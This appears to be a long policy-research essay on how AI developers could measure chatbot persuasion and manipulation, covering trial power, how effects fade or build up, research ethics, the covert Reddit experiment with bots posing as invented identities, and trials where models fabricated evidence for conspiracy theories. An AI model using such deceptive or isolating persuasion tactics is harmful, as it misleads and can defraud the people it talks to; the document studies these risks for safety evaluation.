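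One explanation for why campaigns change few votes in general elections is that by election day voters have already heard the arguments they care about, and the party label tells most of them whom to support. Campaigns did change votes in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to go by. In chatbot trials during the 2024 US campaign, voters similarly shifted much less on the presidential race than on the Massachusetts ballot measure.

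Study participants are paid for their attention and hear only one side. DeepMind's researchers stopped participants from leaving the browser window so that they could not discover that the campaign groups were fictitious. This also kept them from checking the model's claims or looking up the other side. A voter who talks to a campaign's chatbot at home also sees the news and the rival's adverts, so a short trial will probably overestimate how many votes a chatbot would change in a contest between two parties.

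The professional canvassers in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues moved opinions on policy by 6.9 points, while similar work had no average effect on votes in the field experiments Kalla and Broockman studied. The comparison is imperfect because policy opinions are easier to change than party loyalties. Kalla and Broockman also studied human campaigns in one country, before chatbots could answer every objection at any hour. An AI that is more persuasive than a canvasser may still have some effect where canvassers have none.

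The field experiments are a poorer guide to fraud. A con artist tries to isolate the victim, often by insisting on secrecy or urgency, so that the victim hears no other opinions. A conversation with no competing voice is more like fraud than like an election.

An average effect of zero can also hide groups of voters who are open to persuasion. Working America, the canvassing organisation behind the nine new experiments, ran large trials early in the campaign to look for such groups. In a summary of the research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state, choosing voters based on these trials gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations, compared with choosing them by polling and intuition. The groups were hard to predict in advance, and the method found them only in some elections.

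### When a few people account for the whole effect

If a chatbot shifts opinion by an average of one point on a 100-point scale in a trial, everyone may have moved by one point, or one person in fifty may have moved by 50 points while the others did not move. The first possibility is nearly harmless, because a voter who goes from 70 to 69 still votes the same way. In the second, 2% of the audience has changed its mind, which could decide a close election or, if the chatbot is used for fraud, lead those people to lose their savings.

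If 2% of people are susceptible to persuasion by a chatbot, a trial of 1,000 people would contain about 20 of them, though by chance the number could easily be 12 or 28. If half of the participants are in the control group, only about ten of the 20 would talk to the chatbot, which is too few to learn much about who is at risk.

The spread of the answers would not reliably show that a chatbot had moved a few people a long way. If the standard deviation is 25 points in a control group of 500 people, ten people moving by 50 points would raise it to about 26 in a chatbot group of the same size, and chance alone often produces a gap that large. The trial would not reliably detect the average shift of one point either, since that takes about 9,800 people per group.

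Recruiting people who are more likely to be susceptible would make the effect much easier to detect. If a questionnaire could pick out a tenth of the population that included everyone susceptible, one in five of those selected would move by 50 points. The average shift would be 10 points, which a trial could detect with about 130 people per group. Researchers would have to screen around 2,600 people to find them. They would also need to know which questions identify susceptible people, and a trial of the general public is too small to establish that. Working America needed large experiments to find its persuadable voters.

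*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes threats whose audience is a few people who are hard to recruit, such as staff at AI companies.

### Testing a few high-stakes settings

A model's persuasiveness varies too much between topics and audiences to be summarised in one number. DeepMind's researchers prefer a profile of a model's manipulative behaviour to a single score, and suggest testing the model in the high-risk areas where people are expected to use it. A threshold could likewise use a separate test for each setting where manipulation would do the most damage. Google's critical level already covers only chosen high-stakes contexts, so it does not require a universal score.

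This approach works as far as the form of the rule goes. A company worried about investment fraud needs a good test of investment fraud, and whether the same model can sell supplements doesn't affect that test. The cost is also manageable, since paying 10,101 participants £12 an hour for half an hour each would come to about £61,000 before fees.

Choosing which settings to test is difficult, and so is making each test resemble the harm it stands for. DeepMind's finance study asked people to choose between two ordinary-looking funds, neither of which was a fraud. A model that can talk someone into a riskier fund may not be able to talk them into sending money to a stranger. The researchers list mental health, companionship and romance among the settings they did not test, and romance is a common setting for fraud. The developer has to guess which settings to test, because an attacker can choose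 any of them.

High and low results therefore deserve different treatment. If a model is dangerously good at manipulating people in India about money, that is a reason for safeguards even if it has no effect on British voters. A low score in the same study clears the model only for the kind of decision and person tested. A developer that gets low scores in three settings still has to explain why the untested ones are no more dangerous.

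Google has published the materials for running the studies, so other researchers can extend them to more countries and topics. They would have to write new flashcards for each country and topic, and the health results show how much the cards can affect the odds ratio. They could test the cards on a small group first and revise them until the cards persuade about the same share of people in every setting. An odds ratio of 3 would then mean roughly the same thing in a study of Indian farmers as in one of British pensioners.

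## Effects that fade or build up over months

Even a well-designed trial may measure only what participants thought on the day of the conversation. Many harms come months later, so a developer also needs to know how long the effect of one conversation lasts and what repeated conversations do to the same person. Several trials have measured how long the effect lasts, but very few have studied repeated persuasion.

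### How long one conversation's effect lasts

Researchers measure retention by asking participants the same questions again weeks or months later and comparing the AI group with the control group, as they did on the first day.

In the first of their Science trials, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants one month after they had talked with GPT-4o about political issues. For the later trials with debaters and canvassers, which the UK AI Security Institute supported, they invited everyone back in September 2026. The gap was longer than in any earlier follow-up of AI conversations they knew of.

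In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for three rounds. The researchers asked about the theory again after 10 days and after two months.

| Conversation | Time to last follow-up | Share who returned | First effect | Later effect | Retention |
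|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on political issues | 1 month | Not in the paper's main text | Not given for returners | Not given for returners | 36% and 42%, in two sets of conversations |
| Frontier AI on UK policies | 5 to 10 months | About 69% | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Human persuaders on the same policies | 5 to 10 months | About 69% | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo against a conspiracy theory | 2 months | 86% | 16.8 points | No significant change | About 100% |

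The AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points, and plausibly between 0.4 and 3.3, so it kept between 3% and 26% of its original effect. The human persuaders' remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI still led them by 1.5 points, about a quarter of its original lead.

Dropout can bias a follow-up too. If the effect had disappeared in the 31% who did not return, the AI's average effect would fall from 1.9 points to 1.3. The comparison between the AI and the human persuaders is more reliable, because people from both groups returned at similar rates and the AI's lead held when the researchers allowed for uneven dropout. The researchers did not register the follow-up in advance, but they reused the statistical models registered for the original trials.

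In the Science trials, researchers also debriefed participants at the end of the first session, which may have undone some of the persuasion. More of the effect could last among people who aren't debriefed.

Even if the 14% of participants who didn't complete the follow-up had all returned to their original belief, the effect on conspiracy beliefs would still have been 12.7 points. Costello and colleagues corrected their data in September 2026, which reduced the number of participants across their two main experiments from 2,190 to 2,044. The figures in the table predate the correction, but the corrected abstract still reports that the effect remained two months later.

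The conspiracy conversations lasted about eight minutes and those in the Science trials about nine, so length does not explain why one effect lasted and the other faded. A person who learns that his main piece of evidence was false may have no reason to believe it again, while opinions on taxes or immigration depend on a continuing flow of news. Neither team tested this explanation. Whatever the cause, a developer can't apply a retention figure for one kind of belief to another. The conspiracy trial also measured how well a chatbot talked people out of a false belief, and one that talked them into a false belief might have a weaker effect once friends and newspapers contradicted it.

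The effect on donations also faded. Claude Opus 4.6 had raised more for Save the Children than the professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. Fraud can cause lasting harm even if the persuasion wears off, because the victim has already transferred the money, whereas an election campaign's effect has to last until polling day.

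Small studies can make persuasion look more lasting than the evidence justifies. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) relies on a follow-up after 14 to 16 days with 47 people, whose average age was 22.6. The researchers say that only longer studies can show whether the changes persist, strengthen or fade over months.

### Studies of repeated chatbot use

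OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week randomised trial with about 1,000 people and described it in two papers, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The researchers assigned each participant a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and gave them personal, non-personal or open-ended tasks. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

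By the end of the trial, participants were less lonely, but they also spent less time with real people and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. The changes were small, the largest being an estimated rise of 0.10 in emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out that holidays or the season had caused the changes in loneliness and social contact.

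None of these outcomes is persuasion, since people can grow fond of a chatbot without changing their minds and can be persuaded in an afternoon without becoming dependent. Dependence could still make persuasion easier, because a dependent user talks to the chatbot more often and may trust it more. The trial did not test whether participants who became more dependent were also easier to persuade.

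*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included the control group that the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked. The researchers assigned 1,400 US adults to an AI that flattered them, one that challenged them, a neutral one or none. The AI groups had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. Every week, the researchers asked participants whether they preferred the AI's advice to other people's, and recorded what they did with the advice. These measures are closer to persuasion, because people who turn to an AI for advice give it more chances to influence them. But the AI didn't promote a position of its own, so the trial can't show how far it could have moved people towards one.

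Repeated contact may also change how people see the chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every group found it more competent and useful, and felt closer to it, with each session. They also told it more about themselves, although the researchers do not claim that closeness caused this. The chatbot could use such details to tailor its arguments, but personalisation added little to persuasion in the Science trials.

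*Talk2AI* (2026), a public dataset, comes closest to measuring repeated persuasion. Participants discussed one topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with the same model for four weeks, and researchers measured persuasion after every session. Such data can show whether opinions are still changing in the fourth week. To show that the effects of the conversations accumulate, researchers would need to randomly assign people to zero, one, two or four conversations and question them all on the same date. Otherwise, a gradual change could come from news events or from answering the same questions every week.

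### What repeated conversations could add up to

A simple model shows why it matters for a release threshold whether effects fade or build up. Suppose someone talks to a persuasive chatbot once a month. Each conversation moves her opinion by e points, and she keeps a share r of her total shift from one month to the next.

shift this month = e + r × shift last month

With e = 4 and r = 0.4, the shift is 4 points after the first conversation, 4 + 1.6 = 5.6 after the second and 4 + 2.24 = 6.24 after the third. It stops growing when she loses as much each month as the new conversation adds. At that point the shift S satisfies S = e + rS, which gives:

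S = e / (1 − r)

| Monthly retention | After 2 conversations | After 6 | After 12 | Levels off at | Conversations needed to reach 90% of that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 14.8 | 18.6 | 20 | 11 |
| 90% | 7.6 | 18.7 | 28.7 | 40 | 22 |

All three rows start with the same 4-point effect on the first day, but their final levels differ by a factor of six, so a short trial cannot distinguish them. When retention is high, small errors in measuring it also greatly change the predicted final level. The shift levels off at 27 points with r = 0.85 and at 80 points with r = 0.95, and 80 points is more than most people could move on a 100-point scale.

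Effects seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. The one-month follow-up of the Science trials suggests that people retain about 40% of the effect. If they kept only 40% each month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but the longer follow-up still found 14%. The two figures fit together if 40% of an effect survives the first month and what remains then shrinks by about 11% a month. At that rate, eleven monthly conversations would add up to about 14 points, twice the 6.7 points that a constant 40% implies. This is a rough estimate, because it combines two sets of trials with different models and issues.

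*Tailored to you* cites surveys in which around a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults reported using AI every day. If 40% of a shift in opinion remains after a month, about 97% remains from one day to the next, so a chatbot that moved someone's opinion by 0.2 points a day would eventually shift it by about 6.6 points. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take about 245,000 people per group if individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. A model could therefore look harmless in any affordable one-day trial and still have a noticeable effect on someone who used it daily.

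### When the effects stop adding up

The formula assumes that the twelfth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful. Someone who agrees at 90 out of 100 has only 10 points left to move. A chatbot that persuades by supplying information may also run out of new facts about a policy. In the trials with debaters and canvassers, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial agreement and 3.7 among those with fairly high agreement. Hackenburg and colleagues think the lead may have been smaller in the second group partly because those people had less room to move.

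To model saturation, suppose that people start at 50 and each conversation closes 8% of the remaining distance to 100. The first conversation adds 4 points, but later ones add less. The final shift falls from 40 to about 23 points at 90% retention, but only from 6.7 to 6.3 at 40%. Saturation therefore matters most when retention is high, which is also the case that worries a developer most.

People may also become more resistant. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), participants completed a series of tasks with an AI whose explanations were sometimes deliberately misleading. Their trust fell slightly as the tasks went on. They tended to trust the AI less after longer runs of misleading explanations that they had detected (a correlation of −0.28) and more after longer runs of correct ones (0.32). An AI that lied constantly might therefore lose people's trust, but one that was usually helpful could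 keep it and still lie occasionally. The experiment covered one sequence of tasks, so it does not show whether resistance lasts for months.

If each monthly conversation were 20% less effective than the last, the shift at 90% retention would peak at about 11 points after six months and then decline. But conversations could also become more effective, for example if people found the chatbot more competent and felt closer to it, as participants in *Tailored to you* did. The formula would then underestimate the shift.

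A trial with two conversations can't show which of these is right. At 90% retention, the shift after the second conversation would be 7.6 points if effects added up, 7.3 with saturation and 6.8 with growing resistance. After a year, the shifts would be 28.7, 20.8 and 8.5 points. Telling them apart in the second month would take more than 15,000 people per group, while a year-long trial would need only a few hundred.

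### Study length and the time between releases

Many models stay current for less than a year. The Science trials ran from 4 December 2024 to 12 May 2025. In the last trial, the researchers tested the newer, more persuasive version of GPT-4o before they had published any follow-up results for the older version. The trials with debaters and canvassers began in October 2025 with models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the follow-up in September 2026, other researchers had moved on to newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

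Google published its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro three months after it released Gemini 3 Pro. In that time, a developer could complete a one-month follow-up or hold three monthly conversations with each participant. If 40% of the effect lasted from one month to the next, the effect after three conversations would be 94% of its final size. If 90% lasted, it would be only 27%. A short study therefore underestimates the long-term effect most when that effect is large.

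OpenAI's follow-up of GPT-4o was shorter still, at one week. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a study of over 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race, whom OpenAI questioned again about hypothetical party preferences. After a week, the AI conversations had an effect of 0.8%, and the AI audio clips had an effect of −0.72%, slightly opposite to the intended direction. OpenAI waited until after the follow-up to give participants a full debriefing, which included audio clips for the opposing side. A company about to release a model can realistically wait a week, but a one-week result gives little evidence of whether a change in opinion would last until an election.

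### Acting before the long-term results arrive

A developer could run the long study on an earlier model, measure the new model's persuasiveness in a short trial, and assume that the same share of the effect lasts. This works if retention depends mostly on the audience and the topic, but not if new models learn to persuade people more durably. We can't tell which is true from the existing follow-ups. Hackenburg and colleagues pooled six AI models and found an effect of 1.9 points with a margin of error of about 1.5, so estimates for individual models would be too imprecise to compare.

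Such studies cost a modest amount. OpenAI and MIT paid participants $100 each for four weeks, so paying two groups of 1,000 people the same amount would cost about $200,000. A company could start a long study of each model at release and have at least some results by the time the next one is ready.

Another approach is to forecast the long-term effect from the short trial. Turning the formula round gives the first-day effect at which the accumulated shift would reach a harmful level H:

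e = H × (1 − r)

If a developer regards a lasting shift of 20 points as the harm, the first-day threshold is 12 points at 40% retention and 2 points at 90%. Frontier models have reached 12.9 points, just above the 12-point threshold. Ordinary people recruited through Prolific moved opinions by 4.7 points, well above the 2-point threshold, so a developer that assumed 90% retention would have to treat every persuasive model as dangerous. A developer should therefore publish the retention figure it assumes along with the threshold.

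Psychological theory cannot yet predict how much of an AI's persuasive effect will last. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect kept at least as large a share of its initial size as that of human persuaders. Their reasoning might have led them to expect it to fade faster, because people have less time to question an AI's long, rapid messages, and opinions formed with less thought usually fade sooner. First-day results were also a poor guide to later donations, where the AI's large lead over the canvassers was no longer detectable. Researchers would need many pairs of short-term and long-term results, for different models and topics, before they could forecast long-term effects from short-term ones with any confidence.

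A developer can also measure effects after release, when it can see how often people use the model. It could recruit volunteers and randomly decide who gets access first. Comparing heavy users with light users would be misleading, because people choose how much to use a chatbot and the two groups may differ in other ways. OpenAI already obtained consent to analyse individual participants' data in its trial with MIT, so a randomised panel is practical. It would miss fraudsters who use the model in secret, but it could measure how effects accumulate on topics where persuasion does no harm.

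Such a panel could show within three months whether effects were building up quickly, though not the level they would finally reach. If effects simply add up, three monthly conversations of 4 points each would produce a shift of 6.2 points at 40% retention and 10.8 points at 90%. About 460 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. The developer could then tighten its safeguards. It could not do so if it had published the model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run the model, because it cannot recall the copies.

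## Ethical limits on experiments in manipulation

A panel of volunteers could show whether the effects of AI persuasion accumulate over months of conversation, but research ethics limits such a study to topics where being persuaded does the volunteers no harm. This limit matters most for manipulation, because the cases that worry developers are those in which someone is harmed.

### What an ethics board asks for

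Researchers usually submit plans for studies with people to a research ethics board, known in the United States as an institutional review board. Google DeepMind has its own, chaired by independent academics. Boards generally ask for informed consent, risks in proportion to the value of the research, a debriefing and the right to withdraw, each of which makes manipulation harder to measure.

To consent, people must know beforehand that they are in a study and roughly what it involves. Manipulation works covertly, so this warning weakens it. Someone who has just read that the information in a study may be false is harder to fool than a pensioner answering her phone at home. Ethics boards do let researchers withhold some details. In the trials with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was human. They also did not ask participants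 to guess, because the question could have affected their later conversations. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the researchers withheld more, revealing only at the end that the chatbot had a hidden incentive.

To keep risks in proportion, that study left out self-harm, explicit threats and anything illegal. The same rule affects recruitment, because ethics boards are especially careful to protect people who are lonely, confused or in debt, and these people may be the easiest to defraud. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, DeepMind's report on its nine studies, calls it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment. The company therefore measured outcomes less serious than the "significant harm" that the EU's AI Act requires before it bans a manipulative practice.

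In a debriefing, researchers disclose any deception and correct what they can. DeepMind used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. Some beliefs can't be corrected during the debriefing. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* gave participants the right answers to its quiz, except for questions about future events, which nobody could answer yet.

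The right to withdraw lets a participant leave as soon as the pressure becomes unpleasant. A con artist puts much of his effort into keeping the victim from breaking off contact, and a test that participants can quit at any time can't measure how good a model is at that.

### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

One team with links to the University of Zurich did not seek consent at all. It ran its experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider, so the researchers already had a measure of persuasion.

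*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft that the researchers released anonymously, reports that semi-automated accounts commented on 1,061 posts from November 2024 to March 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew only on the post itself. For personalised replies, a second model read the user's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The remaining replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each reply, the system wrote 16 drafts, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted.

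That check let many deceptive comments through. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, in which one claimed to be a survivor of statutory rape, another a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a third a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

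The researchers reported that 18% of the personalised replies won a delta, compared with 17% of the generic ones, 9% of those from the specially trained model and 3% of those by human users. They claimed that the personalised replies did better than 99% of users, and described this as close to a level that experts associate with existential risk from AI.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025. They had not known about it while it was running, and their rules prohibited AI-generated comments. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had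 ever seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell laboratory that studies online communities, asked whether members would still trust that they were arguing with people. Reddit banned the accounts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was sending formal legal demands to the university and the team, and was considering legal action.

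The university's ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and Retraction Watch reported that the researchers did not follow it. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* reports that the committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers never sought approval for personalisation.

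After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication, because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. It later told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that it was not responsible, because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards. This claim is hard to reconcile with the warning. The researchers apologised, took the draft offline and decided not to publish. The university promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before such studies. Neither its inquiry nor Reddit's legal demands appear to have produced a public result.

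### What secrecy added

The researchers had a scientific reason for working in secret. Paid volunteers know they are being observed. On r/ChangeMyView, people chose their own topics and read the replies unpaid, and the bots competed with human commenters. The experiment could also test whether users would notice an AI when nobody had mentioned one, which a trial that discloses its AI can't do. The researchers say that nobody on the forum ever raised the suspicion that AI was involved.

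The comparison with humans is much weaker. The researchers randomly assigned each post one of the three kinds of AI reply, but human users chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. The bots also skipped posts that needed recent knowledge. The researchers then discarded posts that their authors had deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If none of the deleted posts had led to a delta, the 18% would fall to about 8%. The human figure might fall too, depending on how the researchers treated deleted posts when calculating it. Pursuit also objects that the study did not control for other bots or for the way the forum awards deltas.

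A delta is also weak evidence of how much someone's opinion changed or for how long, and it comes from a person who asked to hear counterarguments. The comparison between personalised and generic replies is sounder because the researchers randomised it, and the difference was only one percentage point. Trials with consenting participants had already suggested that personalisation adds little. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics" and that the project's scientific quality was doubtful.

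Researchers could keep some of the natural setting without hiding the whole experiment. The moderators said they are happy to help researchers who approach them first, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. In such a test, the original poster never reads the model's reply, so it can't show whether the reply would have changed their mind. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the bots' comments, suggests consulting the community as well as individuals, disclosing AI authorship and banning invented identities. But disclosure would remove the covert element. A forum could instead agree in advance that some accounts will be AI for the next three months, without knowing which. Its members would be more suspicious than usual, so the results would probably understate the effect on people who suspect nothing.

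### Small stakes and pretend investments

Most researchers accept the limits and replace the harm with something milder. Participants in DeepMind's policy studies could donate as little as 30 cents of their bonus, while a fraud victim might lose $10,000. If a model can get people to give away small sums, it can affect what they do as well as what they say. But people may hand over 30 cents without the care they would take with their savings.

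Participants in the finance studies could stake an extra dollar, which they expected to double, stay the same or halve, so they thought they could lose at most 50 cents. The researchers did not actually invest any money. The task lacks the secrecy and urgency of a real fraud, which could make the effect smaller, but it also gives people little reason to check the advice, which could make it larger.

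DeepMind argues that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society, and that its tasks can indicate this kind of risk. The argument is reasonable for a campaign that shifts millions of people slightly, but weaker for fraud, where the damage comes from relatively few people losing a lot.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories and then correcting them

Researchers can also tell participants something false and correct it before they leave. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, did this in four experiments with 3,996 US adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could take part. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. The consent form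 warned them that some information might be inaccurate.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
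| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

Changes are in points of belief. In every row except the third, the researchers allowed the models to invent evidence. There was no comparison group without a persuasive conversation, but earlier trials of this kind had found almost no change among people who talked to an AI about something else.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.2, which mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theories. It argued against them in 62.5% of those conversations and declined in another 15.6%, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points. As with refusals in the automated tests, this result doesn't show how persuasive the model would be without its safeguards.

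Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then read that the AI might have used fabricated information and confirmed that they understood. In a second conversation, a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the persuader's instructions, rebutted each false claim. After this correction, belief fell by 19.2 points in the experiment with the unguarded model and by 15.4 points with standard GPT-4o, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points lower, respectively, than before the study.

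This is strong evidence that researchers can undo the false belief on average, which makes such a study easier to justify to an ethics board. It is much weaker evidence that the harm would be easy to undo elsewhere. The correction came within minutes, from a system that knew exactly what the first AI had said, and included an admission of deception. Fraud victims rarely get any of these. A few people could also have remained convinced despite the average result. And because everyone received the correction, the trial can't show how long a conspiracy belief would last without one. In the earlier trial, where an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories, the researchers could wait two months before asking participants again because they had no false belief to correct.

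### Testing only with true claims

A developer could avoid deception altogether by measuring persuasion towards true or harmless conclusions. The conspiracy trial can be used to check this method, because the same models argued for both true and false conclusions. When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it was about equally persuasive in both directions, so a test with true claims would have given a fair estimate of its ability to mislead.

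Such a test would have ranked the newer models in the wrong order. Gemini 3 Pro had the largest effect when arguing against conspiracy theories, followed by Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When they argued for the theories, the order was reversed. This is only a warning sign, because the margins of error overlap and an exact reversal among three models would happen by chance one time in six. The reversal may be partly because Gemini obeyed the instruction to promote a theory less often than the other two.

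The averages also did not show that large shifts were more common in one direction. In the experiment with the unguarded GPT-4o, 16% of participants shifted by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Severe harm to an individual probably requires a large shift, and a test with true claims would have overstated how often false claims produce one.

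Telling a model to be truthful does not make a test harmless. GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points when told to use only accurate claims. Costello and colleagues attribute this partly to selective emphasis, in which a model picks suggestive facts and leaves out the context. A developer that checks only whether each claim is accurate would miss this kind of manipulation.

### Whether the tests understate or overstate the danger

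Ethics rules limit the harm that experiments can risk, so researchers have to extrapolate to anything worse. The permitted tests may understate the danger because they warn people, last a short time and leave out many of those most at risk. Susceptibility varied a good deal even in the conspiracy trial. Costello and colleagues estimate that the gap between the effects of arguing for and against a theory was 17.5 points in the least susceptible quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most susceptible. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions.

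DeepMind also suspects that people may be more susceptible when more is at stake. King writes that the company is exploring how to test such situations ethically, including conversations about deeply held beliefs. She does not describe a method, and she cautions that the behaviour the company observed in the laboratory does not necessarily predict what people do elsewhere.

The opposite is also plausible. People may think longer, consult their family or call their bank when their own savings are at risk. Participants may also trust a study's chatbot more than a stranger, since they can assume researchers won't rob them. In the conspiracy trial's last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for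 it raised that share by only 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.5 with Grok 4. Neither increase was statistically significant, although both models had moved private belief by more than 20 points.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when their reputation is at stake. If so, a measure of private belief would overstate how far a false story spreads. But the researchers could not ethically get people to publish conspiracy theories, so they measured only whether people said they intended to. Willingness to publish is also a poor measure for fraud, because a victim who sends money in secret doesn't risk their reputation.

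Researchers could test whether resistance grows with the stakes, at least below the ceiling, by giving participants a bonus of either $1 or $50 at random. A chatbot would try to talk half of each group into putting the money in a bad investment, while the other half read flashcards. Everyone would get their money back at the debriefing. Suppose the chatbot raises the share who invest by 10 points when the bonus is $1 and by 4 points when it is $50. Detecting that 6-point difference would take about 2,200 people in each of the four groups, and the larger bonuses would cost at most about $220,000. A much smaller effect at $50 would suggest that small-stakes trials exaggerate the danger, while a similar effect at both amounts would make those trials harder to dismiss. Participants would still be investing money they had received a few minutes earlier, which people may risk more readily than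 their savings.

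## How well the other risk categories are measured

Ethics also limits research on biological weapons, because researchers can't let volunteers make a dangerous virus to test whether a chatbot helps. Yet OpenAI kept its thresholds for biology and cyberattacks in the same revision that dropped persuasion. Anyone who thinks persuasion is too hard to measure to have a threshold has to show that biological and cyberattack risks are easier to measure.

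### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

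The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They knew the goal of each task but received no instructions for reaching it. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

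The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible both with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters and with AI making success 2.6 times as likely.

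The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

There were some signs that AI helped people make partial progress. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned, because they added the analysis only after so few people had finished.

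The trial may overstate the danger because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. It may understate the danger because 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and more skilled users might have got more help. Newer models may also be more useful than those of mid-2025.

A conclusive trial would take about 100,000 hours of participants' time if each person spent 156 hours in the laboratory. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, would require about 320 people in each of two groups. A persuasion trial with two groups of 800 people, each taking half an hour, needs 800 hours.

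### Biological safeguards as a precaution

Developers acted before they had such evidence. In May 2025, before the trial had started, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against helping people make weapons and against theft of the model. The company had started preparing these measures although its previous model did not need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them, including filters that check conversations for help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls.

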